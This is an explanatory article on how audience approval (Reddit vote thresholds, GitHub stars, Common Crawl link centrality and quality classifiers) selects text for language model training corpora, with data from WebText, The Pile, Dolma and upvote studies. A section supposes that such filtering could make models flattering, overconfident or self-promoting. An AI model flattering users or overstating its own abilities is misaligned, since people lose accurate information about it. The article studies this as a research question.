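# Audience approval as a filter on language model training data: upvotes, engagement and quality classifiers

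## From web crawl to training corpus, and where audience approval comes in

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, its training corpus, much of which comes from the public web. Developers keep some web pages and drop many more, and several influential rules for choosing them depend on the approval of an audience. Such a rule might keep a page because readers on the discussion site Reddit voted for it, because a Wikipedia editor cited it, or because its wording resembles that of pages approved in one of these ways. An audience-approval filter is any rule that keeps or drops training text on these grounds.

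People write differently when they hope for approval. A model trained on approved writing might therefore learn its style as well as its facts, and describe itself, argue and advise in ways that audiences like. Whether this happens depends on how developers build the corpus and what they do to the model afterwards.

### Pretraining, base models and assistants

Training begins with pretraining. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the penalty is −log p. In base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 1 bit for a token given a 50% chance and about 6.6 bits for one given a 1% chance. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to minimize the total penalty over the corpus.

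In this procedure, a passage has influence because it is in the corpus, and more if it appears there several times. Nothing marks it as true, kind or well written, so the choice of documents matters a great deal at this stage.

The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a 2024 study for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack points out that base models do not reliably follow instructions and are of little use to most people without further training. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Its methods include instruction tuning, where the model learns from example requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where paid workers rank several answers to the same prompt and the model is trained to produce answers like those they ranked highly. These rankings are also a form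 of audience approval, though the workers follow written instructions about which answers to prefer.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining and post-training in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for its Olmo 3 models along with the models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter stage called midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then a stage for handling long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. About 6% of the midtraining tokens are instruction data of the sort used in post-training, so even the base model has learned from some examples of how an assistant answers. A recent base model is therefore not necessarily a pure record of the web.

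### Common Crawl and what developers throw away

Many web corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and offers the copies for free. Baack examined 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of Common Crawl. It supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. Common Crawl adds a new crawl almost every month, and by its own count the October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. The August 2026 crawl, which was of similar size, covered 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites), and about a third of its page addresses were new to the crawler (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*).

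Common Crawl's staff reject the common claim that its data covers the whole web. The crawler samples pages from each site and never copies a large site in full, and its coverage leans towards English. When Baack wrote, *The New York Times* and Facebook were among the sites that blocked it.

Even so, developers discard most of it. Raw pages contain navigation menus and error messages, and the crawler can end up in networks of junk pages that exist only to sell things. Some pages contain pornography or hate speech, which Common Crawl deliberately keeps because researchers may want to study them. Many pages are also copies of one another, which wastes computing time and makes a model more likely to memorise passages word for word.

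Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Rules on spam, repetition and language cut these to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original pool. *CuraWeb* (2026) used similar steps but removed duplicates first, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blocklist of spam and adult sites then removed only another 2.3 billion. Whichever step comes first removes the most documents, so these counts are a poor guide to which kind of junk is most common. They do show that developers can discard most of a crawl before considering anyone's approval.

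### Direct, delegated and imitated approval

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter as having two parts. A utility function gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism uses that number to decide what to do with the document, for instance to keep it if it scores above 0.9. The mechanism can also set how many times each document appears. An illustrative curve from Ettinger and colleagues drops the 40% of documents with the lowest quality scores and repeats the top 5% seven times. Approval filters differ from other filters in that their scores derive from people liking or endorsing something.

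Approval is direct when people vote on the item itself or on a post that points to it. OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. In *Data, Data, and Data*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Held calls the upvotes a "human-sourced" signal of quality and notes that the method favours genres popular on Reddit, such as news. Users voted on the Reddit post, but the corpus took the linked page, whose author may have been writing for quite different readers.

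Delegated approval is a by-product of things people do for other purposes. A Wikipedia editor cites a web page to support a sentence, and a website owner links to another site to send readers there. A developer can treat either act as an endorsement. Common Crawl does this with links before any AI developer uses the data. For each web domain it computes a harmonic centrality, the sum of 1/d over all other domains, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from that domain to the one being scored. If three domains link to a site directly and ten more are two links away, they add 3 + 5 = 8 to its score. Baack explains that the crawler is more likely to visit a domain with a high score and takes more pages from it, with an adjustment for how recently it last fetched them. Common Crawl (2026) confirms that link-based scores still guide the crawler. Its engineers prefer harmonic centrality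 partly because it is harder for spammers to manipulate than PageRank, the measure associated with Google. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes PageRank as open to tricks such as farms of linked spam pages. People also link to pages they despise, so a link is only a loose endorsement, but it affects every corpus that starts from Common Crawl.

A filter based on imitated approval can keep pages that no reader ever endorsed. A developer collects approved text as a reference corpus, trains a quality classifier to tell it from ordinary web text, and keeps whatever the classifier scores as similar. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, with WebText as part of the reference corpus. Baack describes a well-documented case, Pile-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl made by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. Its reference corpus was the text of pages that Reddit users had linked to up to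 April 2020 and upvoted at least three times. EleutherAI set the similarity threshold to get the amount of text it needed, so a higher target would have let in pages less like the approved ones. Held also covers a related method, which drops any page that a small language model trained on Wikipedia rates as too improbable.

Other filters don't involve approval. A length rule counts words, a language filter identifies the language, and deduplication compares documents with one another. Albalak and colleagues distinguish between matching a target, as when a developer looks for text like Wikipedia, and diversifying, which aims to remove redundancy while still covering the whole range of text. A classifier trained to recognize approved text matches a target, while deduplication diversifies.

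Filters that don't use audience approval can also change the mix of writing. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested a widely used family of rules, which check things such as a page's word count and average word length, on the company's own selection of good technical pages. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of the mathematics, code and science sets. Reflection AI therefore sorted pages by subject first and wrote separate filters for each. To judge those filters, it had a language model grade sample documents from 0 to 4, following instructions that staff wrote by hand, so the standard of quality was the developer's rather than an audience's.

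### What writers value, show and get rewarded for

Self-presentation is how a writer chooses to appear to an audience, and it may differ from what the writer privately thinks or does. Online, writers rarely know who will read them, so they write for an imagined audience and adjust their tone to what they expect those readers to like.

A man who has just finished his first five-kilometre race might post about it on a running forum under the title "Six months ago I got out of breath on the stairs". He thanks the forum for its encouragement and tells beginners never to give up. He leaves out that he skipped about half of his training and walked a good part of the last kilometre. He values time with his daughter, who talked him into running, but his post shows perseverance. Readers reward the before-and-after story and its grateful ending, and they would have rewarded it just as much if he had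 invented the detail about the stairs.

When a man posts about his running, a vote-based filter records the approval the post received, and the corpus keeps what he chose to show. Neither records his reasons for running. A model that learns from a million such posts gets good evidence of how people tell this kind of story but rather poor evidence of how they train. The difference need not come from dishonesty, since most people tidy up a story before telling it to strangers.

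### Four links from filter to assistant

The claim that approval filters teach models the self-presentation that audiences reward has four parts, and it needs all of them:

- Selection: the filter really does keep text that an audience approved of.
- Difference: approved text differs from the rest in voice or in the values it expresses.
- Transfer: a model that trains on the approved text takes on the difference.
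- Survival: the difference is still there after post-training.

Selection can fail because a filter's score may not match the audience's actual approval. Three upvotes, for example, may come from three people who voted in a hurry. Classifiers raise a further worry, which Baack quotes from the EleutherAI researcher Leo Gao, that heavy filtering may favour pages that superficially resemble good text in ways that satisfy the classifier.

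A filter changes how common a trait is when it keeps documents with that trait at a different rate from the rest. For example, if a pool of 1,000 posts includes 100 boastful ones, and a filter keeps 10 of those and 30 of the other 900, boastful posts rise from 10% of the pool to 25% of what remains, because the filter kept them at three times the rate of the others. If it had kept 4 and 36, it would still have discarded 96% of the posts, but the boastful share would have stayed at 10%. In general, the odds that a kept document has a trait equal the odds in the original pool multiplied by the keep rate for documents with the trait and divided by the keep rate for those without it. The enormous losses between crawl and corpus are therefore little evidence of a change in voice, and researchers have to compare kept and dropped text directly to find one.

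Even a large difference in the corpus may not carry over to the model. A base model learns many voices, and the prompt determines which one it uses, so a shift in the corpus may appear only when the prompt leaves the voice open. Web prose is also only part of the training data. In Reflection AI's mixture, English web text makes up 35% of the tokens, slightly less than code, and science and mathematics make up nearly a quarter.

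Outsiders have the most trouble checking whether the filter's effects survive post-training. Developers use post-training to change how a model talks, so it could erase a manner that came from the corpus. It could also produce the same manner by itself, since the workers who rank answers may like what Reddit voters like. If a finished assistant is flattering or pious, the filter is therefore only one possible cause. Better evidence comes from comparing models that differ only in their pretraining text, or the same model before and after post-training.

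Evidence for one link does not establish the next. For example, a good study might show that upvoted posts contain more boasting than others without showing whether a model trained on them produces any.

### More virtuous, or louder?

People who accept that audience approval shapes training data, and through it models, can still disagree about the result. One prediction is that training on approved text makes models look more virtuous than people are. Audiences like generosity, fairness and a willingness to admit mistakes, so writers display these traits, and filtering by approval makes them more common in the training data. Survey researchers use the term social desirability bias for a similar human tendency to answer questions about oneself in ways others will view favourably. A model with this bias would score higher on patience and honesty in a self-report questionnaire than the average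 respondent.

The rival prediction is that training on approved text makes models more self-promoting, so that they sound surer than they should and rate their own work too highly. People can only upvote posts they notice, so approval may favor eye-catching ones, such as those that make bold claims or report spectacular successes.

The two predictions overlap more than they seem to. The runner's post is warm and encouraging, but it also promotes the runner. Both predictions are consistent with a model calling itself generous. They differ on modesty, with the first implying more of it and the second less. The informative tests therefore examine how a model claims credit, how confident it sounds and whether it ranks itself above others.

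The kind of approval probably matters as well. Wikipedia editors cite pages for facts that a reader can check, so a corpus selected by their citations might contain little first-person writing. A model trained on it would probably have a dry, impersonal voice, which fits neither prediction. It is also hard to measure whether a model is "more virtuous than people are", because people's questionnaire answers already contain some social desirability bias. A model that merely matched those answers would describe itself as better than the respondents behave.

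## Vote thresholds in corpus building, from WebText to GitHub stars

A vote threshold is the minimum score a post needs before it, or the page it links to, is included in a training corpus. On Reddit the score is upvotes minus downvotes, so a post with ten upvotes and seven downvotes has a score of 3, the same as a post with three upvotes and no downvotes. OpenAI required a score of at least 3 for WebText, and several later corpora used the same threshold.

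### The WebText recipe

Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They wanted to train it on as many kinds of text as possible, hoping it would learn tasks from examples that occur naturally on the web, such as an article that quotes a French sentence and then translates it into English. Common Crawl was the obvious source, but their early experiments with it turned up many unintelligible pages. Another team had dealt with this problem by keeping only the Common Crawl pages most similar to the test it wanted its model to pass. Radford and colleagues did not want to assume in advance which tasks their model would face, so they looked for pages that people had judged worth reading. Paying people to filter a whole crawl would have cost far too much, so they used links that Reddit users had already voted on.

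OpenAI built WebText from all 45 million links to other websites that had scored at least 3 on Reddit. Software downloaded the pages and separated the main text from menus and other clutter. OpenAI then removed duplicates, cleaned the rest with rules it did not publish, and dropped every Wikipedia page, because many language tests draw on Wikipedia and a model trained on it might already have seen the test material. According to EleutherAI's *WebText Background*, the cleaning also removed pages that were not in English. The version used for GPT-2 has no links from after December 2017. It holds slightly over 8 million documents and 40 GB of text, or about 5,000 characters per document.

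All 45 million links collected for WebText had already passed the vote threshold. The reduction to 8 million documents came from dropping pages without usable text, removing duplicates and applying the cleaning rules. OpenAI did not report how many links scored below 3, so nobody outside the company knows what share the threshold excluded.

Radford and colleagues call the score a rough indicator of whether other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". They don't mention accuracy or good prose, and a page of jokes can qualify as easily as a textbook chapter. GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight language-modelling tests, so the corpus was clearly good enough. But they did not publish a matching model trained on pages that had not been filtered by votes, so it is unclear how much the votes contributed to those results.

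### OpenWebText and OpenWebText2

OpenAI released neither WebText nor the code that built it, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made an open reproduction, OpenWebText. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021) lists their steps. They extracted the URLs from all Reddit posts, removed duplicates and anything that was not a web page, downloaded the rest, and discarded pages that were not in English. They then removed near-duplicate documents, followed by those shorter than 128 tokens. EleutherAI counts 8,013,769 documents and 40 GB of text in the result, almost exactly the size of WebText.

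To find near-duplicates, software turns each document into the set of all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. If each has 100 runs and they share 70, the similarity is 70/130, or 0.54, which is above Gokaslan and Cohen's limit of 0.5, so the pair counts as duplicates. Shortcuts make the search feasible for millions of pages. EleutherAI's researchers estimated that comparing every pair in their collection would have taken several hundred thousand years.

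The published list of steps for building OpenWebText includes no minimum score. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, names OpenWebText among the corpora built with votes, but it cites another programmer's version. The list may leave the step out, but anyone who uses OpenWebText as a substitute for WebText is relying on a vote threshold that its own description does not confirm.

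The rule for OpenWebText2 is much clearer, because EleutherAI released the code and kept the pages that failed. The corpus covers Reddit posts from 2005 to April 2020, in all languages. The raw version holds 69,547,149 pages, and the filtered version 17,103,059. According to *Dataset Replication*, EleutherAI's instructions for rebuilding the corpus, the threshold applies to the combined score of all posts that contain a given link. If three posts of the same article each score 1, the total is 3 and the article stays, although no single post would have met OpenAI's rule. If one post scores 5 and another −4, the total is 1 and the article is removed, though the first post would have been enough under OpenAI's rule.

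Some of the missing 52 million pages were duplicates. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), the paper on the larger EleutherAI corpus that contains OpenWebText2, gives a duplicate rate of 28%. EleutherAI's instructions put the score filter before the removal of duplicates. If the 28% refers to pages that passed the score filter, then about 23.8 million pages had a combined score of 3 or more, and the filter removed about two-thirds of the pages EleutherAI downloaded. Pages in the final version were also longer, averaging about 3,850 bytes against 2,790 in the raw version.

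This makes OpenWebText2 unusually useful for testing whether approved text differs from the rest. For each page, both versions list the scores, the titles of the Reddit posts and the subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) where they appeared. A researcher could compare the voice of pages just below the threshold with that of pages far above it, all of which at least one person had thought worth posting. The data have become harder to get, though. The *OpenWebText2* page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many AI datasets, now marks the copy there as defunct because the source data are unavailable.

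### Votes for a link, text from somewhere else

Reddit users vote on a post, but the text comes from the page it links to, so all three corpora leave out the post's title and the discussion under it, which Reddit users wrote. The linked page's author may not know of the subreddit where it was upvoted.

If the man who wrote on a running forum about his first five kilometres had instead published the story as a text post on Reddit, it could have collected thousands of upvotes and still not have entered WebText, because there was no outside page to download. If he had put it on his own blog and somebody else had linked to it on Reddit, a score of 3 would have been enough. WebText would then contain a story written for his blog's readers, and Reddit users' votes would have decided only whether it was included.

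The votes therefore mainly determine which publishers get in. Held's lecture slides, as noted earlier, list news among the genres that gain. *The Web Centipede* (2017) studied how news links spread between Reddit, Twitter and the message board 4chan. In six subreddits, among them politics, worldnews and AskReddit, it counted about 600,000 links to mainstream news sites and 76,000 to alternative ones such as Breitbart and Infowars. Twenty sites received 89% of the mainstream links, and twenty received 99% of the alternative ones. The study counted only news links, in subreddits chosen because people there post a lot of news, so Reddit's outbound links as a whole must be more varied, but where users do link to news, a few newsrooms supply most of the text.

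Corpora made without votes also contain plenty of news. The corpus in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) comes from Common Crawl alone, and its most common domains include CNN, *The New York Times*, scientific publishers such as Springer, and Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr, where anyone can publish. Personal writing is probably more common on the blog hosts than in a newspaper. If so, choosing pages by Reddit votes on links could lower the share of first-person writing in a corpus, and a model trained on WebText would have less material for learning how people other than journalists present themselves.

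### Corpora that contain the voted text itself

Other developers collect text that people voted on directly. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the largest of which, Stack Overflow, is for programmers. Gao and colleagues kept the top three answers to each question, provided they had at least three upvotes, and set no minimum for the question itself. The result is 15.6 million documents from 365 sites. They left out the vote counts and all other metadata, so the training data includes the answers that passed the filter but not their scores.

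Writers and voters on these sites share a purpose, and someone answering a question on Stack Overflow knowingly writes to satisfy the people who will vote on the answer. Those voters can also run the code to see whether it works, which isn't possible with a news story or a personal anecdote. So a corpus of upvoted answers should reflect the style its audience rewards much more directly than WebText does, though part of what that audience rewards is being right.

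The Pile also contains discussions from Hacker News, a forum about technology and start-ups, which Gao and colleagues selected by replies instead of votes. Discussions there branch because a comment can have several replies. To turn one into a single text, their software starts from a top-level comment and repeatedly moves to the reply that itself has the most replies. They chose this as a simple way to get long conversations. At each branch, the rule keeps the comment with the most replies and drops the others, whether or not the people replying agreed with it. Hacker News makes up only 0.6% of The Pile, but the rule is a clear case of selection by engagement without approval.

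Some form of approval helped select about 41% of the text in The Pile, counting the repeats that Gao and colleagues gave to sources they rated highly. OpenWebText2 makes up 10.0% and Stack Exchange 5.1%. Another 18.1% is Pile-CC, the part of Common Crawl that a classifier selected for its resemblance to OpenWebText2. Code from GitHub, a site where programmers publish their projects, adds 7.6%, and it also had to pass a popularity test. Most of the remainder, such as research papers, books and court opinions, was included because of its source.

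Dolma includes Reddit posts and comments themselves, 377 million documents that supply 89 billion of the corpus's 3.06 trillion tokens, or just under 3%. Soldaini and colleagues removed comments with a score below 3, a threshold they report only for comments. After looking through samples, they judged posts to be better than comments, so they set a lower minimum length for posts, 400 characters instead of 500. They also excluded anything that its author had deleted or a moderator had removed, and everything from 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that had a lot of adult content.

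Soldaini and colleagues give two reasons for the threshold, both from earlier research on Reddit. Low scores are more common among comments buried deep in a thread and among comments likely to start an emotional argument. The second reason amounts to using votes to make the corpus calmer, which could affect what a model learns. Their reported experiment on the Reddit data does not show whether votes have this effect, because it compared ways of laying out the text and did not vary the threshold. The length rule may well have influenced the voice of the corpus more than the vote threshold did. Its 500-character minimum for comments, about 85 words, excludes one-line jokes, even highly upvoted ones.

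Soldaini and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on Reddit text arranged in three ways: every post and comment as a separate document, comments joined into dialogues, and whole threads joined together. They chose separate documents, which gave the best results on their tests. A reply upvoted for its patience with a rude question is therefore separated from that question in the training data.

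### Stars for code

GitHub users star projects partly to bookmark them and partly to show approval. Gao and colleagues took code only from projects with more than 100 stars, and said they were copying WebText's approach. The assumption that popular projects contain better code was untested.

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) from BigCode, an open collaboration that builds models for writing code, tested a much lower threshold. They trained one model of 1.1 billion parameters on 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript, and another on only those files from projects with at least five stars. More than 40% of the files came from projects with no stars. Raising the threshold from five to ten would have removed only another 5% of the data.

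In one test, the model had to fill in a single line missing from a working program and scored only if it reproduced the line exactly.

| Language | All code | Five or more stars | Lines reproduced, all code | Lines reproduced, five or more stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 75.6 GB | 26.6 GB | 42% | 37% |
| Java | 110 GB | 35.8 GB | 64% | 54% |
| JavaScript | 82.7 GB | 20.8 GB | 61% | 57% |

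The other test was to write a whole function from a description. Ben Allal and colleagues sampled many attempts at each problem and estimated the chance that at least one of a hundred would pass a set of hidden checks. The star filter lowered this chance by 3–6% in every language on both problem sets. Of the four filters they tried, it hurt performance the most. Removing near-duplicates more strictly gave small gains on the same problems, and they did this for their final model.

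The smaller amount of code left after filtering can't fully explain why the star-filtered model did worse. The filter removed 69% of the data, so a training run of the same length would go over each remaining file about three times as often. But Ben Allal and colleagues point out that the star-filtered model fell behind early in training, before either model had run short of fresh code. They don't establish what else caused the gap. Popular projects may tend to be large and built around their own conventions, while the tests require short functions that stand alone.

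The experiment tested one small model in three languages and measured programming skill, which is very different from voice or values. But because code can be run, its quality can be tested independently of audience approval, and on that test, filtering by approval gave worse results. Most prose has no similar test, so developers who filter it by votes have rarely been able to check how well votes track quality.

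### Why developers moved away from direct votes

Upvoted links can supply only a small part of the text used in a large pretraining run today. OpenWebText2 covers fifteen years of Reddit links, up to April 2020, and its filtered version comes to about 16 billion tokens by Gao and colleagues' count of tokens per byte. Pretraining for Olmo 3, in 2025, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, of which OpenWebText2 would make up less than 0.3%. Lowering the vote threshold would not help much, since even the raw version has only about three times as much text.

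A classifier has no such limit, and EleutherAI had already used one for Pile-CC. Olmo 3's web filter uses quality scores, and Reflection AI's filters for its 2026 Beam model use a standard that the company wrote itself. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues judged the quality of web pages by simple rules, such as removing paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, rather than by votes or classifiers. Dolma's Reddit comments are the latest of these cases with a published vote threshold, and they stop in March 2023.

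Votes still influence newer corpora indirectly, as when developers train a classifier with upvoted posts from the subreddit r/ExplainLikeImFive as examples of good writing. Outsiders cannot determine whether any leading commercial model is still trained on text chosen directly by vote count. Soldaini and colleagues point out that companies rarely disclose even the size of their corpora, let alone the sources.

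### Approval before any filter

Training data taken from Common Crawl without a vote filter still depends on a form of approval, because the crawler favours sites with high harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely other sites link to them.

Between 2013 and 2016, Baack recounts, Common Crawl depended on lists of addresses donated by other organisations, mainly the search company blekko. Those donations dwindled, and the engineer who joined in 2016 had the job of finding good pages automatically. Following links from page to page brought in a lot of spam, so he ranked domains by centrality instead. The pages in crawls from before 2017 were therefore gathered differently from those in later crawls.

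The crawler now works from a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023. A single crawl at that time fetched three to five billion pages, so at least four in five addresses were left out of any one crawl. Each address takes on the score of its domain, and Common Crawl sets the cut-off at whatever score fills the crawl. Unlike the Reddit threshold of 3, this threshold varies, so a site that qualifies one month may miss the next month's crawl without having changed. Sites with very high scores, such as Wikipedia, are always included. About half of each crawl consists of addresses fetched in earlier crawls.

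Here, approval comes from people who run websites and place links on them. Every linking domain has the same weight, so at equal distance a link from a national newspaper adds no more than one from a gardening club. This is more even-handed than giving popular sites more weight, but readers without a website have no influence. And since the whole domain gets one score, a dull page on a famous site is more likely to be included than an excellent page on a site that few others link to. Baack concludes that sites connected with digitally marginalised communities are less likely to be included.

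Common Crawl's director defends the limit on the crawl's size by arguing that a crawl ten times as large would reach lower-ranked pages and collect more junk, which users would then have to filter out, as he told Baack. This is very plausible for spam. But the limit also means that a page from a site with few links to it may be left out before any developer's classifier can score its text.

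## What upvotes measure and what kind of writing earns them

A Reddit post starts with a score of 1 because the site counts its author as the first upvoter. To reach 3, the threshold OpenAI used for WebText, it needs two more upvotes than downvotes from other people. That is much easier in a busy subreddit, where thousands of people may see a post within the hour, than in a quiet one, where perhaps five do.

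### How often a post reaches a score of 3

Suppose every voter has the same chance of liking a post, ignores earlier votes, and upvotes the post if they like it and downvotes it if they don't. With ten voters, the post needs at least six upvotes to pass, since six against four is a lead of two. With a hundred, it needs at least 51. The binomial distribution, which gives the chance of a certain number of heads in a series of coin tosses, then gives the chance that the post passes.

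| Share of people who like the post | Chance of passing, ten voters | Chance of passing, a hundred voters |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 13% |
| 50% | 38% | 46% |
| 60% | 63% | 97% |

With ten voters, a post that most people like fails more than a third of the time, and a post that most people dislike passes about a quarter of the time. With a hundred voters, the threshold separates the two quite well. Exposure can therefore matter as much as merit. A post that 55% of people like has an 82% chance of passing with a hundred voters, which is higher than the chance for a post that 60% like with only ten.

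A fixed threshold probably also favours large subreddits, where more people vote on each post. Most of the studies below avoid this problem by ranking each post or comment against others in the same subreddit or thread. Two of them also use a much stricter cutoff than the corpora do, one counting only the top quarter of posts as approved and the other only the top 5% of comments. Their results describe clearly successful posts and comments, and posts that barely reach a score of 3 may be more like ordinary ones.

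Recorded scores are a little unreliable. Kuutila, Rantala and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Programmers Laugh?*, point out that Reddit deliberately blurs the scores it displays. They also found that Pushshift, an archive of Reddit data, saves posts very soon after they appear and rarely updates their scores, so they fetched the scores again from Reddit. A developer who filtered by Pushshift's scores would reject many posts because their scores were saved before most readers had seen them.

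Under Reddit's informal etiquette, users should upvote whatever contributes to the conversation and downvote what is off-topic. An upvote cast on that basis doesn't certify that a post is true, and voters can also upvote because they agree, find a post funny or want to thank someone.

### Early votes and overlooked posts

Real voters can see how others have voted. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested how much this affects them, using 101,281 comments on a social news site. Over five months, they randomly gave new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The first person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and these comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. Because the assignment was random, differences in quality can't explain the gap. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected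 them.

Glenski and Weninger (2017) ran similar experiments on Reddit in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* and got rather different results. One early upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and its chance of reaching a score of 2,000 by about 25%, but upvotes on comments had no reliable effect. Downvotes lowered the final score of posts by about 5% and of comments by 37%. One likely reason is that Reddit normally shows high-scoring comments first, so a comment downvoted early drops out of sight before other readers can offset the vote.

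These averages cover all posts, and a single vote matters more to a post near the threshold. In the example with ten voters, a post that half of people like passes 38% of the time. If one of the ten voters is a friend of the author who always upvotes, the post passes 50% of the time.

Many good posts get no early upvotes. Gilbert (2013), in *Widespread Underprovision on Reddit*, found that among links that later became very popular, Reddit users had overlooked 52% the first time somebody posted them. Few people browse new posts, and everyone else sees only what those few have already upvoted. An overlooked page gets another chance to enter a corpus only if someone posts it again.

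Timing and fame affect scores too. Kuutila and colleagues tried to predict the scores of 139,718 posts on r/ProgrammerHumor from their words, topics and posting times, and their best model explained only 10% of the variation. Posts did best on weekends between 2 and 3 pm UTC. Several of the words that best predicted a high score came from the signatures of well-known cartoonists or from screenshots of jokes by popular Twitter accounts, one of which had half a million followers. Some of what voters rewarded was therefore already popular elsewhere. Counting words doesn't measure how funny a joke is, so the other 90% of the variation is some mixture of luck and humour.

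### Who votes on Reddit

Only people with an account can vote, and Reddit's users have never been representative of the public. The Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* (2016) reported that 67% of Reddit users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. OpenAI stopped collecting links for WebText shortly afterward, in December 2017.

The audience has since grown. Pew's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* found that 26% of American adults use Reddit, up from 18% in 2021. Use still varied widely by age and sex in Pew's 2023 survey, with 44% of adults under 30 using the site compared with 3% of those 65 and over, and 27% of men compared with 17% of women. Reddit counted about 108 million daily users in early 2025, slightly under half of them in the United States. These figures cover all users, and frequent voters may be a narrower group. The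 voters who chose the pages in WebText were probably younger and more often male than the people who would vote on the same links today.

### Readable, confident posts

Wording has a measurable effect on votes. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, drew on 11 million posts from 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. They counted a post as highly upvoted if its score was in the top quarter for its subreddit that month, and compared it with posts in the bottom half from the same subreddit and day. They left out the posts in between to make the contrast clearer. The resulting sample had about 813,000 posts, with three from the bottom half for every highly upvoted one.

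They then grouped posts that had a similar chance of success based on factors other than wording, such as how often the author posted and how well their recent posts had scored. Within these groups, they estimated how each feature of the text changed the odds of a high score, meaning the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one. A post in this sample starts with a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. The table shows the effect of having one standard deviation more of a feature than average, where standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely posts vary.

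| Feature of the post | Odds multiplied by | A 25% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion rather than asking for specific help | 1.43 | 32% |
| Easier to read | 1.40 | 32% |
| More adverbs, such as "very" | 1.05 | 26% |
| More words for positive emotion | 1.04 | 26% |
| More comparisons, such as "greater" and "best" | 1.03 | 26% |
| More hedging, such as "maybe" | 0.97 | 24% |
| More toxic | 0.95 | 24% |
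| More like a casual status update | 0.94 | 24% |
| More of its sentences are questions | 0.71 | 19% |

Clarity and an invitation to talk affect upvotes far more than tone does. Posts that hedge earn slightly fewer upvotes and posts that use emphasis or comparison earn slightly more, which favours a confident voice, as people who expect approved text to be louder would predict. But each effect is so small that keeping only the top quarter of posts would hardly change how much hedging a corpus contains. Toxic posts also earn fewer upvotes, which favours more considerate writing, but this effect is just as small.

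Stories of achievement did no better in votes than stories of personal struggle. They did slightly better at winning awards, which users paid for at the time. For Reddit Gold, a rarer paid award, words about power and status lowered the odds by 6% and words of sadness raised them by 6%. Readers who pay for awards therefore seem to prefer vulnerability to boasting, although there were few Gold awards to analyse.

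Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan call these effects causal, assuming that no unmeasured factor affects both wording and votes. This is a strong assumption, because people who write clearly may also have better ideas, and an attached picture may affect votes more than the wording does. The estimates were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.76 between the first and second halves of the period. The study left out anyone who hadn't posted in the first two weeks of May, so it provides little evidence about people who post once and leave.

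### Jokes and politeness in comments

Comments reply to someone, so readers may reward different qualities in them. Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, collected 16,000 comments from 80 popular subreddits, all with scores in the top 5% for their subreddit. Half came from a period starting in 2016 and half from 2022. They gave GPT-4o each comment and the one it replied to, and asked for up to three qualities that might explain the upvotes. After merging similar answers, they had 64 values for the first period and 72 for the second.

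The model labelled 48% of the comments relatable and 42% humorous. It detected humour among the top comments of every subreddit in both periods, except r/legaladvice in 2022. Prosocial qualities such as politeness and compassion appeared in fewer communities, 56 of the 80 in the first period and 49 in the second. Two people checked the labels on 160 comments and agreed with 77% of them. They disagreed with each other most about "relatable", the most common label.

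This part of the study included only comments that people had approved of, so it can't show whether jokes are rarer among other comments. GPT-4o may also have judged the comments too favorably. It did not name any quality for 135 comments, most often because they contained offensive language or personal attacks. Goyal and colleagues suggest that its post-training makes it avoid praising such material.

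A second test did compare approved comments with others, using up to 2,500 comments from the top 5% and the same number from the bottom 70% for each subreddit and period. Software rated every comment for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, and the researchers combined these ratings into one measure of prosociality. Among subreddits where the relationship was statistically clear, more prosocial comments were less likely to have high scores in 76% of them in the first period and 82% in the second. Exceptions included r/aww, which is for pictures of cute animals, and r/science, where prosocial comments had more than five times the odds of a high score.

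These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that audiences reward displays of virtue, but they do not show that voters dislike kindness. The software rates wording, so a dry joke between friends would get a low rating for supportiveness without being unkind. If voters mostly want to be amused, polite but unremarkable replies will do badly simply because they aren't funny.

### Personal experience

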